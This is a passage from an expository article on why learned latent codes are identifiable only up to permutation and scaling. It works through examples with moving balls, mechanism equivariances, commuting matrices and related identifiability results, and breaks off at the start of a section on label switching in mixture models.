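# Permutation and Unit-Scaling Symmetries in Learned Representations: Why Latent Codes Are Recovered Only Up to Order and Scale

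## Latent codes and what it means to recover one up to a transformation

A latent code is the list of numbers a machine-learning model uses to describe one input, such as an image or a sentence. Each position in the list is called a dimension. The training data do not contain these numbers. The model learns them while training on another task, usually rebuilding its input or predicting what comes next, and that task often fixes neither the order of the list nor the units of its entries. Two copies of one model, trained on the same data from different random starting points, can put the same quantity in different positions and measure it on different scales, yet make identical predictions. These freedoms to reorder the list and to change units are called permutation symmetry and unit-scaling symmetry, respectively. Both make it hard to say what a given dimension stands for. Researchers study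 them as part of identifiability, the question of how much of a hidden structure can be determined from the data.

### Two balls and a camera

A camera films a red ball and a blue ball. Each moves along its own vertical track, so neither ever hides the other. Only the height of the red ball, z₁, and the height of the blue ball, z₂, change between images. Together these two numbers form the true code z = (z₁, z₂). In the examples below, the red ball is at 1 metre and the blue ball is at 3 metres, so z = (1, 3). In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) trained models on small synthetic images of this kind.

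A rendering function g (the camera and the scene in front of it) turns the heights z into an image x = g(z). The model receives only x. Its encoder f maps the image to a learned code, ẑ = f(x), and its decoder maps the code back to an image. If the data are video rather than separate images, there is also a mechanism m that maps the heights at one moment to the heights at the next. *Properties from Mechanisms* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2021) uses bouncing balls and includes their velocities in the hidden state, because a ball's position alone does not determine where it goes next. A simpler rule is enough here. Each ball sinks to half its height every second, so (1, 3) becomes (0.5, 1.5).

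The balls have different colours, red and blue, and separate tracks so that each image corresponds to exactly one pair of heights. If they looked alike and could move anywhere in the picture, swapping them would leave the image unchanged, and as Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues (2023) observe in *Object-centric architectures enable efficient causal representation learning*, there would be no clear answer to which ball is the first. The rendering function would then not be injective, because two different lists of numbers would produce the same image. Even with distinct colours and tracks, the images don't determine whether red or blue should come first in the list.

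### Why a good reconstruction leaves the code open

Suppose the encoder outputs the sum and the difference of the heights instead of the heights themselves. For the image above, it returns (4, −2). The decoder can add the two entries and halve the result to get 1, subtract them and halve the result to get 3, and draw the balls at those heights. The reconstruction is perfect even though neither dimension of the code is the height of a ball.

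This construction works for any invertible transformation h. If the encoder returns h(z) and the decoder applies h⁻¹ before rendering, the output is g(h⁻¹(h(z))) = g(z) = x, the original image. More images cannot distinguish the two models, because both produce the same output for every image. This holds even if h stretches and bends the plane of heights.

Lachapelle and colleagues show that good reconstruction does not guarantee good recovery of the latent code. In one of their experiments, the balls move in two directions, and the learner uses either an unrestricted decoder or an additive one, which must draw two separate pictures and add them. Reconstruction errors were similar, at 0.02 for the unrestricted decoder and 0.03 for the additive one. The researchers then scored, out of 100, how well the parts of each learned code predict the positions of the individual balls under the best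 pairing of parts with balls. Over ten random initialisations, the additive decoder averaged 92.2 and the unrestricted one 53.9, so the rebuilt images alone gave no reason to prefer the better code.

Models that predict labels have the same freedom and somewhat more. A model that only answers whether the red ball is above the blue one might encode the two heights, or the two heights plus the brightness of the room, with a final layer that ignores the brightness. Its answers are the same either way. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, uses this construction to prove that predictions alone do not determine whether a representation is compressed or free of irrelevant information. The paper's general criterion is that a model's input-output behaviour determines whether its internal code has a property exactly when every admissible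 code that yields the behaviour has the property. Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, states that in practice, without identifiability, two trainings on the same data can end in entirely different accounts of how the data arise.

### Reordering, changing units and mixing

A permutation reorders the dimensions. With two dimensions, the only reordering besides leaving them in place is a swap, which turns (1, 3) into (3, 1). The matrix P for this swap has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

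A rescaling multiplies each dimension by its own nonzero constant. Measuring the red ball in centimetres, for example, gives (100, 3). A negative constant also flips the sign. For example, measuring the blue ball downwards gives (1, −3). The matrix D of a rescaling is diagonal, with the constants on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Rescaling and then permuting gives PDz. With the constants 100 and −1, Dz is (100, −3) and PDz is (−3, 100). Permuting first, with the same constants, gives a different code, (300, −1). Both orders produce the same family of possible codes, though, because any DP can be rewritten as a PD with the constants rearranged.

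Mixing makes a dimension depend on several of the original ones. The sum and difference are an example, where A has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and Az = (4, −2). In the general linear case, A may be any invertible matrix. Such a matrix has the form PD exactly when each row and each column contains a single nonzero entry, so adding even one more nonzero entry breaks that form. For instance, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) turns (1, 3) into (1, 4). The first dimension still depends only on the red ball, but the second now depends on both balls.

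Many theorems also leave a constant offset undetermined, so the learned code is PDz + c. Mansouri and colleagues interpret the scale as a change of units and the offset as a change of intercept, like measuring heights from a tabletop instead of the floor. The offset rarely matters, except for claims about what a value of zero means.

A transformation a is an equivariance of the mechanism m if applying it before or after m gives the same result, a(m(z)) = m(a(z)). Swapping the balls is an equivariance of the sinking rule because swapping (1, 3) and then halving gives (1.5, 0.5), and so does halving and then swapping. If only the ball in the first position sank, the swap would not be an equivariance, since swapping first would give (1.5, 1) and swapping afterwards would give (3, 0.5). Ahuja and colleagues prove that knowing the mechanism determines the code up to an equivariance of the mechanism.

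A quantity is invariant under a transformation if the transformation leaves it unchanged. The sum of the heights, 4, is invariant under the swap but not under a change from metres to centimetres. The ratio of the heights is invariant under a common change of units but not under the swap. The number of entries equal to zero is invariant under both permutation and rescaling. For example, (0, 3) still has one zero entry after the list is reordered or rescaled.

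### What "identified up to" means

A learning method identifies the code up to a set of transformations G if every solution that fits the data equals the true code after some transformation in G. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) write this condition for a single encoder as f∘g = h, with h in G. Rendering the hidden numbers as an image with g and then encoding that image with f must have the net effect of a transformation in G.

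The same h must apply to every image. An encoder that listed red first in some images and blue first in others would not have recovered the heights up to a permutation, even though each code on its own would look like a reordering of the true heights. This can happen when the data fall into disconnected regions. Lachapelle and colleagues give an example in which the pairing of learned and true dimensions changes from one region to another. To rule this out, they need the extra assumption that the hidden numbers fill a connected region.

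The definition also assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit them, so it describes the best recovery that any amount of data could allow. An actual training run may not achieve it.

The usual sets, from the strictest guarantee to the loosest, look like this when the true code is (1, 3):

| Set of transformations | Form of the learned code | One code it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recovery | z | (1, 3) |
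| Permutation with rescaling | PDz | (−3, 100) |
| Permutation with a separate distortion of each axis | each entry is an invertible function of one true entry | (27, 1), by swapping and cubing |
| Any invertible linear map | Az | (4, −2) |
| Any invertible map | h(z) | (1, 4), from (z₁, z₂ + z₁²) |

A larger set of allowed transformations gives a weaker guarantee, but the sets in these rows are not all nested. Under the definitions of Joshi and colleagues, cubing each entry acts on each axis separately but is not linear, while taking sums and differences of entries is linear but mixes the axes. So neither the axis-wise set nor the linear set contains the other. Apart from offsets, their intersection is exactly permutation with rescaling.

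The two kinds of recovery also preserve different properties. If a method recovers the heights up to a distortion of each axis, some dimension still tracks only the red ball, which is why *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) treats this as the simplest and most interpretable case. But distances along that dimension mean little, since heights of 1, 2 and 3 metres might appear as 1, 8 and 27. Recovery up to a linear map turns equal changes in a ball's height into equal changes in the code, so when a ball rises steadily, the code moves along a straight line at constant speed, though that line may run diagonally across all the axes.

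A method's place in the table depends on what it assumes. For example, Wu first derives recovery up to a linear map plus an offset for a class of nonlinear decoders, then tightens this to permutation, scaling and offset by assuming that the hidden coordinates vary independently within each of several groups in the data. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, use the term strong identifiability only for exact recovery and call anything less weak identifiability.

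Some methods recover blocks of dimensions rather than individual ones. If the balls move sideways as well as up and down, the true code has four entries, (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂). A method may separate the balls without fixing the axes that describe each ball's position. One run might use the horizontal and vertical axes, and another the two diagonals. The code is then recovered up to a permutation of the blocks and an invertible map within each block. An observer can tell which numbers belong to the red ball, but the ball's height may not have its own dimension.

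### Agreement between runs and agreement with the hidden quantities

"Recovering the code" can mean two things, which Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) separate in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. Statistical identifiability means that repeated training runs agree with each other. A representation is statistically identifiable up to a set H of transformations if, for any two runs that reach the lowest possible expected loss, with encoders f and f′, there is some h in H for which f(x) and h(f′(x)) differ by at most a tolerance ε on essentially all inputs. Structural identifiability means that the runs agree with the hidden quantities u that produced the data. For every such run, some h in H must bring f(x) to within ε of u(x).

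Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If h∘f = u and h′∘f′ = u, then f = h⁻¹∘h′∘f′, and h⁻¹∘h′ is also in H because Nelson and colleagues require H to be a group (closed under combining and inverting). In the two-ball case, suppose one run lists blue before red in centimetres and another lists red before blue in metres. Both are relabellings of the true heights, so each is a relabelling of the other. When the match with u holds only to within δ, the runs agree to within 2Cδ, where C bounds how far the transformations can stretch distances.

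The converse fails, because runs can agree with one another up to permutation and rescaling without recovering the heights. Suppose a spring couples the balls so that they tend to rise together, with each height having variance 1 and the two having correlation ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Let the training procedure return two uncorrelated linear combinations of the heights, the more variable one first. The covariance matrix has the rows (1, ρ) and (ρ, 1), and its principal directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Every run therefore returns the sum and the difference of the heights, apart from signs and constants. The runs agree up to permutation and rescaling, but none has a dimension for the red ball's height alone. If H is widened to all invertible linear maps, the same runs do recover the heights, because a linear map turns the sum and difference back into the heights. Both agreement and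 recovery are therefore defined only relative to a choice of H.

Nelson and colleagues give a plainer case from ordinary statistics, in which an analyst fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. Under the standard conditions the best line is unique, so every analyst with enough data finds the same coefficients. These coefficients identify only the straight line nearest to the curve, in a suitable sense, and not the curve itself. Something similar can happen with masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in parts of an image hidden during training. They cannot always reconstruct the hidden parts, so their codes may be stable from run to run while matching only an approximation of the process behind the images.

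Agreement between runs is therefore useful evidence about the training procedure and the data together. Its practical advantage is that anyone can check it by training twice. Checking structural identifiability requires access to the hidden quantities, for example by measuring the balls directly, so researchers usually test it on synthetic data.

For many systems it is unclear which quantities a code should contain. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities related by two physical laws: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Two numbers are enough to fix all four, so a code that holds only temperature and current describes the circuit as completely as one that holds all four quantities. Which list counts as the true one depends on what the code is for. Xi and Bloem-Reddy are wary of "true" latent variables for a related reason, since the idea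 assumes both that such variables exist and that the model contains the process that generated the data. They propose starting from the task and checking whether its result stays the same under every transformation that the data cannot rule out. If a code for two balls is known only up to permutation and rescaling, detecting whether anything moved between two images meets this condition, but telling which ball is higher does not.

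## Why a symmetry of the mechanism becomes an ambiguity in the code

A model trained on separate images may use any invertible code. Video narrows the choice because consecutive frames show how the hidden numbers change. Ahuja and colleagues prove that if the learner knows the mechanism m, then under certain assumptions only the equivariances of m remain as ambiguities. Their proof shows how each symmetry of the mechanism leads to another code that fits the video equally well.

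### The condition on the encoder

At time t the balls are at heights z_t, the camera records x_t = g(z_t), and a second later the heights are z_{t+1} = m(z_t). Since g is one-to-one, its inverse g⁻¹ turns each frame back into heights. Consecutive frames are therefore related by

x_{t+1} = g(m(g⁻¹(x_t))).

For the sinking balls, read from the inside out, this means: recover the heights, halve them, and draw the result. The learner doesn't have g, so it does the same with its own encoder f and decoder f⁻¹. It encodes the frame, applies m to the code and decodes. An encoder is admissible if this produces the right next frame from every possible frame x:

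f⁻¹(m(f(x))) = g(m(g⁻¹(x))).

When the balls start at (1, 3), they sink to (0.5, 1.5). An encoder that returns the sum and the difference gives (4, −2). Halving this gives (2, −1), which correctly decodes to 0.5 and 1.5. An encoder that returns (z₁, z₂ + z₁²) gives (1, 4), and halving this gives (0.5, 2). The decoder then puts the blue ball at 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 metres instead of 1.5. Two frames of video therefore rule out this second code, which separate images could not do.

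### The proof in both directions

The theorem shows that an encoder f is admissible exactly when f = a∘g⁻¹ for some invertible map a that commutes with m. Such an encoder outputs a(z) when the true code is z.

First, let f be any admissible encoder. Apply f to both sides of the condition. On the left, f cancels f⁻¹, which leaves

m(f(x)) = f(g(m(g⁻¹(x)))).

Every frame comes from some pair of heights, so write x = g(z). On the right, g⁻¹ cancels g:

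m(f(g(z))) = f(g(m(z))).

Now let a stand for f∘g, the net effect of rendering the heights and then encoding the picture. The equation becomes

m(a(z)) = a(m(z)) for every z.

So a commutes with m, and a is invertible because f and g are. Since f = a∘g⁻¹ by definition, every admissible encoder belongs to the family.

For the other direction, take any invertible a that commutes with m and build the encoder f = a∘g⁻¹. Its decoder is f⁻¹ = g∘a⁻¹. Encoding, applying m and decoding gives

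f⁻¹∘m∘f = g∘a⁻¹∘m∘a∘g⁻¹
= g∘a⁻¹∘a∘m∘g⁻¹
= g∘m∘g⁻¹.

The second line replaces m∘a with a∘m, and the third cancels a⁻¹ against a. The result is the true relation between frames, so f is admissible and every equivariance occurs as an ambiguity.

More video of the same kind can't resolve the ambiguity. The encoder introduces the change a, the mechanism m acts, and then the decoder removes a. If applying a before m gives the same result as applying it after, the decoder cancels the change completely and every frame stays the same.

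Time is not essential to this argument. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that the ambiguities of a generative model are exactly the transformations that both its class of decoders and its class of latent distributions allow. If the decoder is unrestricted, only what is known about the hidden numbers can reduce the ambiguity. They use this result to rederive the theorem for mechanisms with random noise, where applying the map a before or after the mechanism need only give the same probability distribution. Their version uses two time steps and doesn't need the smooth decoder that Ahuja and colleagues require in the noisy case.

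### What different mechanisms leave open

An ordinary autoencoder reproduces the frame it receives, so its mechanism is the identity, m(z) = z. Every invertible map commutes with the identity, so as a special case of the theorem, a code learned from separate images is determined only up to an arbitrary invertible map.

Halving is more informative, but it still allows many codes. Every invertible matrix A commutes with it, since A(z/2) = (Az)/2. Some nonlinear codes do too. For example, if both heights are positive, the code (z₁, z₂²/z₁) turns (1, 3) into (1, 9). A second later, the heights are (0.5, 1.5) and the code gives (0.5, 4.5), which is half of (1, 9).

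Any invertible mechanism also commutes with itself. The smooth invertible maps that commute with a given one form its centralizer, and Bonatti, Crovisier and Wilkinson point out in *Centralizers of C¹-generic diffeomorphisms* that it always contains all the powers of the map. An encoder can therefore output where the balls will be in one second instead of where they are now. If the decoder winds the state back by a second before drawing it, the video still fits perfectly. When the mechanism is halving, this only changes the units. If the balls influence each other, the red ball's next height depends on both current heights, so the time-shifted code mixes them. So knowing one invertible mechanism is never enough for exact recovery unless something else restricts the encoder.

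How much more ambiguity remains depends on the kind of mechanism. A typical n × n matrix commutes with an n-dimensional space of matrices, so a linear mechanism on two numbers usually leaves two free constants. For smooth nonlinear mechanisms on a compact space, *The C¹ generic diffeomorphism has trivial centralizer* (2008) proves that the typical one commutes with no smooth map except its own powers. However, in whole regions of mechanisms, an arbitrarily small change can bring back extra symmetries. The mechanisms of interest in practice are also far from typical, since they often describe interchangeable objects or physical laws that hold in any units.

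Using several mechanisms reduces the ambiguity. If the state evolves by m₁ at some times and m₂ at others, and the learner knows which applies when, then a single map a must commute with both. The proof above applies to each mechanism separately, so only the equivariances they share remain. Bouncing balls already have two mechanisms, since they fly freely between collisions and exchange momentum during them. Ahuja and colleagues suggest creating more by changing the balls' masses or filming under different gravity.

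### Three linear mechanisms and a cube

A code of two numbers is enough to show how mechanisms differ. We consider only linear changes of code, a(z) = Az, where A has rows (p, q) and (r, s). The table gives the matrices that commute with each mechanism, and the calculations follow.

| Known mechanism | Matrices A that commute with it | Swap allowed | Rescaling allowed | Mixing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
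| Halving both heights | every invertible matrix | yes | separate for each axis | yes |
| diag(0.9, 0.5) | diag(p, s) | no | separate for each axis | no |
| Rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | rows (p, q) and (q, p) | yes | one common factor | yes |
| The coupled matrix, and cubing at other times | identity and swap, each with either sign | yes | common sign flip only | no |

Suppose the red ball keeps 90 per cent of its height each second and the blue ball keeps 50 per cent, so the mechanism is D = diag(0.9, 0.5). Then AD has rows (0.9p, 0.5q) and (0.9r, 0.5s), while DA has rows (0.9p, 0.9q) and (0.5r, 0.5s). These products agree only if q = 0 and r = 0. A must then be diag(p, s), where p and s can be any nonzero numbers, so the unit for each ball's height can be chosen separately. Swapping the balls is not a symmetry of this mechanism because they sink at different rates. If the heights are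 (1, 3), the swapped code is (3, 1), which D would move to (2.7, 0.5). But the balls actually move to (0.9, 1.5), whose swapped code is (1.5, 0.9).

The same calculation works in any number of dimensions. A matrix A commutes with a diagonal mechanism with entries λ₁, …, λ_n only if A_ij(λ_i − λ_j) = 0 for every entry of A. If the λs are all different, every off-diagonal entry of A must be zero.

The restriction to linear maps matters even in this simple case, because D excludes linear mixing of the two balls but not all nonlinear mixing. Since 0.9^6.58 is about 0.5, z₁^6.58 halves every second, just as z₂ does. For positive heights, the code (z₁, z₂ + z₁^6.58) therefore also commutes with D, even though its second entry mixes the two balls.

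Suppose each ball now moves a tenth of the way towards the other every second. This mechanism, C, has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and it takes (1, 3) to (1.2, 2.8). Requiring AC = CA gives r = q and s = p, so A has rows (p, q) and (q, p), with p² ≠ q² to keep it invertible. Setting p = 0 and q = 1 gives the swap, and setting q = 0 gives a common change of units. The two heights can no longer have separate units, because the mechanism adds part of one height to the other, and adding metres to centimetres gives the wrong answer.

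With p = 2 and q = 1, A has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and each dimension of the code depends on both balls. A commutes with C because AC and CA both have rows (1.9, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.9). For example, the heights (1, 3) have the code (5, 7), which C moves to (5.2, 6.8). Moving the balls first gives the heights (1.2, 2.8), whose code is also (5.2, 6.8).

C leaves the sum of the heights unchanged and shrinks their difference to 80 per cent of its value. The sum and the difference therefore behave like two uncoupled balls, and each can have its own scale. The matrix A multiplies the sum by p + q and the difference by p − q. So C leaves two free constants, as D does, but they rescale combinations of the heights, which mixes the individual heights.

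Finally, add a second known mechanism that at certain known times cubes each height, taking (z₁, z₂) to (z₁³, z₂³). A matrix with rows (p, q) and (q, p) now also has to satisfy

(pz₁ + qz₂)³ = pz₁³ + qz₂³

for all z₁ and z₂. Expanding the left side produces the terms 3p²q z₁²z₂ and 3pq² z₁z₂², which have no counterpart on the right. Either p or q must therefore be zero. The one that is not zero equals its own cube, so it is 1 or −1. Only the swap and a common sign flip are left, along with their combination and the unchanged code. The mixing matrix fails at once: it encodes (1, 3) as (5, 7), whose cubes are (125, 343), whereas cubing first gives (1, 27) and then the code (29, 55).

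The permutation and scaling symmetries of a mechanism thus set the minimum ambiguity in the code. If swapping the balls commutes with every mechanism in the video, neither more footage nor better training will settle their order. The ambiguity may be greater than this minimum. Although C acts alike on both balls, it does not determine the code up to order and a common unit, since (5, 7), which mixes the two hidden numbers, fits as well as (3, 1). Removing the mixing requires a further constraint, such as the second mechanism here or an assumption about how the hidden numbers vary.

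Ahuja and colleagues show how much of the ambiguity a family of known pushes can remove. Their mechanisms have the form Mz + b, where the matrix M is fixed and the push b varies. If A commutes with the mechanisms for two pushes b and b′, then subtracting one condition from the other gives A(b − b′) = b − b′. With M = diag(0.9, 0.5) and pushes of (0, 0) and (1, 1), the matrix diag(p, s) must leave (1, 1) unchanged, so p = s = 1 and the known size of the push fixes both units. If only the red ball were pushed, the blue ball's unit would remain undetermined.

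Their full theorem also covers nonlinear codes. It requires distinct eigenvalues for M, at least n + 1 different pushes that together act in every direction, where n is the number of hidden numbers, and a technical condition on a that the researchers conjecture to be unnecessary. The code is then correct except for a constant offset. Often even an offset is impossible, because adding c to every state commutes with these mechanisms only if Mc = c. The matrix diag(0.9, 0.5) has no such nonzero c, but C leaves (1, 1) unchanged, so under C the code could add the same constant to both heights.

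### Imitation when the mechanism is unknown

A learner usually doesn't know the mechanism exactly. It may know only a class of candidates, and then it has to choose an encoder f and a mechanism m̃ together. The condition becomes f⁻¹∘m̃∘f = g∘m∘g⁻¹, and the steps of the earlier proof now lead to

a∘m = m̃∘a, or equivalently m = a⁻¹∘m̃∘a.

If m̃ is the true mechanism m, then a is an equivariance of m, as before. If m̃ is a different mechanism, it reproduces the behaviour of m after a change of latent coordinates, which Ahuja and colleagues call imitating m. They prove that every admissible encoder arises in one of these two ways.

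Their example is addition and multiplication. The exponential function turns sums into products, so z₁ + z₂ = log(exp(z₁) × exp(z₂)), and a mechanism that multiplies can imitate one that adds. This formula returns one number, but a mechanism must return a new state. To do that, the true rule can add the second number to the first and keep the second, taking (z₁, z₂) to (z₁ + z₂, z₂). The rival rule works on positive numbers and multiplies the first by the second, taking (w₁, w₂) to (w₁w₂, w₂). Under the true rule, the state (1, 3) moves to (4, 3). In exponential coordinates, the same state starts at about (2.72, 20.1) and moves to (54.6, 20.1), whose logarithms are 4 and 3. A learner who knows that the rule is addition can reject the exponential code, but one who considers both rules possible cannot.

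Imitation also brings back the swap that diag(0.9, 0.5) ruled out. Suppose the learner knows only that the mechanism is some diagonal matrix. It can list the blue ball first and choose diag(0.5, 0.9). The code (3, 1) then moves to (1.5, 0.9), which is correct for the swapped list. The rates still distinguish the balls, but nothing determines which rate belongs in the first position. Among linear codes, the remaining ambiguities are exactly permutation and rescaling. If D′ is the learner's diagonal matrix, AD = D′A allows a nonzero entry A_ij only where the jth rate in D equals the ith rate in D′, so when the rates are distinct, each row of A has at most one nonzero entry. A learner that mistakenly assumed from the start that the matrix was diag(0.5, 0.9) would fit every frame perfectly but always have the balls reversed.

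If the class includes all matrices, the learned code can also mix the original dimensions. For any invertible A, the matrix ADA⁻¹ acts on the code transformed by A just as D acts on the original code. With the sum and the difference as the code, D = diag(0.9, 0.5) becomes the matrix with rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7). This model is equally accurate, but its two dimensions are coupled even though the balls don't affect each other. Conversely, the coupled matrix C becomes diag(1, 0.8) in the same coordinates, so a diagonal learned linear mechanism alone is no evidence that the objects move independently. Changing the code in this way doesn't change the eigenvalues, which are 0.9 and 0.5 for D.

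Results for practical training methods have this form. González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2024), in *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification*, study a method that learns to pick out the true next observation from a set that also contains random ones. They prove that, if the noise in the hidden state is Gaussian, the method recovers the code up to an affine map Lz + b, and a linear mechanism A only as LAL⁻¹. They also show that the method needs some model of the mechanism. In simulations with a hidden state of three numbers, it recovered 99.0 per cent of the state's variance, measured up to an affine map, when it learned a linear mechanism, 99.5 per cent when given the true mechanism, and 73.6 per cent when the identity replaced the mechanism.

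*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) adds actions, such as commands to a robot, and requires the code to follow a standard Gaussian distribution, which fixes its scale. For linear mechanisms with Gaussian noise, training then recovers the code y = Qz, where Q is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). The mechanism Az + Bu, for action u, becomes QAQᵀy + QBu in the learned code. Every orthogonal Q achieves the same minimum loss. These matrices include swaps, sign flips and rotations that mix all the axes, so the axes remain ambiguous even though the scale is fixed.

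In the least restrictive case, the class of candidate mechanisms might be every function that a large neural network can express. The class then contains a∘m∘a⁻¹ for practically any a, so the mechanism constrains the code hardly more than an autoencoder does. Any further restriction has to come from elsewhere, such as the noise or a penalty during training.

Adding a candidate mechanism can also reduce the ambiguity, if that mechanism actually occurs in the data. Ahuja and colleagues separate the mechanisms that occur from those the learner only considers possible. Suppose the balls follow diag(0.9, 0.5) at some times and diag(0.5, 0.9) at others, and the learner knows both matrices but not when each applies. Swapping the coordinates is admissible because it turns each matrix into the other. If diag(0.9, 0.7) also occurs and is added to the learner's list, the swap would require diag(0.7,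 0.9), which is not on the list, so the order is settled. Adding diag(0.7, 0.9) to the list would make the swap admissible again, even if that matrix never occurs in the data.

The same trade-off appears in models without a time step. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) uses a few hidden factors to summarise the effects that many measured variables, such as the units of a neural network, have on each other. Any invertible distortion of a factor leaves the behaviour of the measured variables unchanged if the rules out of the factors undo it. If the rules that compute the factors are affine, and each factor is the only direct influence on at least one measured variable, each factor is fixed up to scale and offset. In simulations, the average correlation between learned and true factors, after the best pairing, was 0.83 where the rules into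 or out of the factors were linear and 0.63 where both were nonlinear.

### Where the assumptions fail

The proof cancels f against f⁻¹, which assumes perfect reconstruction. Ahuja and colleagues call this "obviously a strong assumption". Without it, an encoder could map every frame to (0, 0). Halving (0, 0) gives (0, 0), so the codes would satisfy the mechanism exactly but contain no information about the balls. Methods that predict the next code without reconstructing the image need an extra training term to prevent this collapse.

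Smaller errors matter when a transformation almost commutes with the mechanism. Under diag(0.9, 0.89), the balls at (1, 3) move to (0.9, 2.67), while a model with the two factors swapped predicts (0.89, 2.7). The theorem excludes the swap, but a model with errors of a few centimetres may still learn it. Zhang and colleagues bound this effect in their own setting. They show that the mean squared distance between the learned code and the nearest rotated copy of the true one is at most a constant times the encoder's excess loss divided by a margin. The margin measures how much more predictable the true hidden directions are than any nonlinear alternative, so a small excess loss guarantees little when the margin is also small.

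Current systems can fall far short of the commutation condition for a learned mechanism, which requires that encoding a frame and then predicting agrees with waiting and then encoding. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested this agreement in three models that learn a latent mechanism in order to control simple simulated bodies. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, agreement ten steps ahead was 30 per cent for TD-MPC2, 64 per cent for DreamerV3 and 97 per cent for LeWM when the models saw images. When they were given the true physical state instead, all three scored above 95 per cent. None of the models solved its tasks from images by faithfully following the true dynamics. Missing information was only part of the problem, because LeWM also failed when the images were replaced with a sufficiently complicated invertible transformation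 of the state. The theorem is of little use for describing the codes of such models, since they don't meet its main condition.

One-to-one rendering fails whenever a frame omits part of the state. A single picture of a thrown ball can show it on its way up or on its way down, and the next frame differs between the two. Then g⁻¹ does not exist, and the relation between consecutive frames that started the proof cannot be written down. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider cut the input of TD-MPC2 and LeWM from three frames to one, the error in reading velocity from the code rose from about 10 per cent of a shuffled baseline to about 130 per cent. González Laiz and colleagues recommend feeding in several consecutive frames as one observation, which can restore the one-to-one relation. Xi and Bloem-Reddy expect that cases where nothing restores it would need a substantially different theory.

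The condition must also hold for every state, so the data have to include all of them. Suppose the coupled balls always start at equal heights. The matrix C leaves (2, 2) at (2, 2), so nothing ever moves. On these states the mechanism is the identity, and any invertible relabelling of the common height fits the data, however much video we collect. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues require actions to vary in every direction even when the state is held fixed. If a hand always pushes the blue ball by an amount that depends only on the current heights, we cannot separate the effect of the push from the ball's own motion using the data.

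## Unordered axes: when the items described are interchangeable

Three balls roll without friction on a rectangular table, bouncing off each other and off the edges. They differ only in colour. Each ball needs four numbers, two for its position and two for its velocity, which form a block b = (x, y, u, v). The full code z = (b₁, b₂, b₃) has twelve entries. Since the balls obey the same laws of motion, a single function F gives the next state of any ball from its own block and the blocks of the other two, whose order does not matter:

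b₁ becomes F(b₁, {b₂, b₃})
b₂ becomes F(b₂, {b₁, b₃})
b₃ becomes F(b₃, {b₁, b₂}).

If we swap the first two blocks, the first position holds b₂ and the other two balls are b₁ and b₃, so the mechanism puts F(b₂, {b₁, b₃}) there. This is the state the second ball would have reached without the swap. Swapping before the mechanism acts therefore gives the same result as swapping afterwards, which makes the swap an equivariance of the mechanism. As a result, no amount of video can determine which ball's block comes first.

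The argument works only if the four numbers describing each ball are reordered together. Suppose one ball is at x = 1 with velocity 2 and another is at rest at x = 5. A second later they are at 3 and 5. If we swap only their positions, the ball at 5 has velocity 2 and the ball at 1 is at rest, so the model predicts 7 and 1 instead of 5 and 3. The code for three balls therefore has 3! = 6 allowed reorderings, one for each order of the balls, rather than the 12! = 479,001,600 possible if all twelve numbers could be reordered separately.

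Lachapelle and colleagues use a looser definition, in which a permutation respects the blocks if it maps each block onto a block. It may therefore also reorder the numbers within a block, which allows 3! × (4!)³ = 82,944 reorderings. The laws of motion exclude most of them because velocity changes position and not the other way round, so x and u cannot be swapped. On a square table, exchanging x with y and u with v for all three balls would also be allowed, because it reflects the whole scene in a diagonal. This would double the count to 12.

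Some models also store numbers about pairs of items, such as whether one toy block leans on another. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, arrange these numbers in a table whose entry (i, j) describes how item i relates to item j. If the items are reordered, the table's rows and columns must be reordered in the same way, and the actions must be matched to the new order. In their example, a robot can push a red or a blue block, and two models store the blocks in opposite order. The models make identical predictions and decisions once the blocks that each action affects are swapped to match. Without that swap, "push the first block" would move the red block in one model and the blue block in the other, so their predictions would differ.

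### Balls of different mass

Unequal masses seem to give the balls an order, but whether they do depends on where the model keeps the masses. In a head-on elastic collision between balls of masses m₁ and m₂, the first velocity changes to

v₁′ = ((m₁ − m₂)v₁ + 2m₂v₂) / (m₁ + m₂),

and the formula for v₂′ exchanges the subscripts. If a 1 kg ball moving at 4 metres per second hits a 3 kg ball at rest, the velocities (4, 0) become (−2, 2).

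Suppose first that the masses are known constants of the mechanism, with 1 kg attached to the first position in the code and 3 kg to the second. An encoder that lists the balls in the opposite order returns (0, 4). The mechanism then computes a collision in which the heavy ball is moving and predicts (6, 2), but the correct answer in the swapped order is (2, −2). The mechanism is no longer equivariant to the swap, so the order can be determined from the video. With three balls, two of 1 kg and one of 3 kg, the two light ones could still be swapped, so two of the six orders would remain possible.

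The code can also contain the masses if the picture shows them, for instance through the size of each ball. With mass first in each block, the code is (1, 4; 3, 0) before the collision and (1, −2; 3, 2) afterwards. If the blocks start in the opposite order, (3, 0; 1, 4) becomes (3, 2; 1, −2), which is the same result with the blocks swapped. Each mass stays with its ball, and the formula works in either order. A reader can now tell the balls apart, and a modeller could choose to list the lighter one first, but the law of collisions does not require that order.

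In an intermediate case, the masses are constants but the learner has to estimate them. It can then reverse the order of the balls and masses together, just as it could exchange the two sinking rates earlier. The symmetry breaks only if the masses are known in advance and attached to positions.

### Label switching in mixture models

Statisticians knew this problem long before neural networks learned latent codes. A mixture model describes data as coming from several groups. With two equally common groups, each spread around its own centre with variance 1, the density of an observation x is

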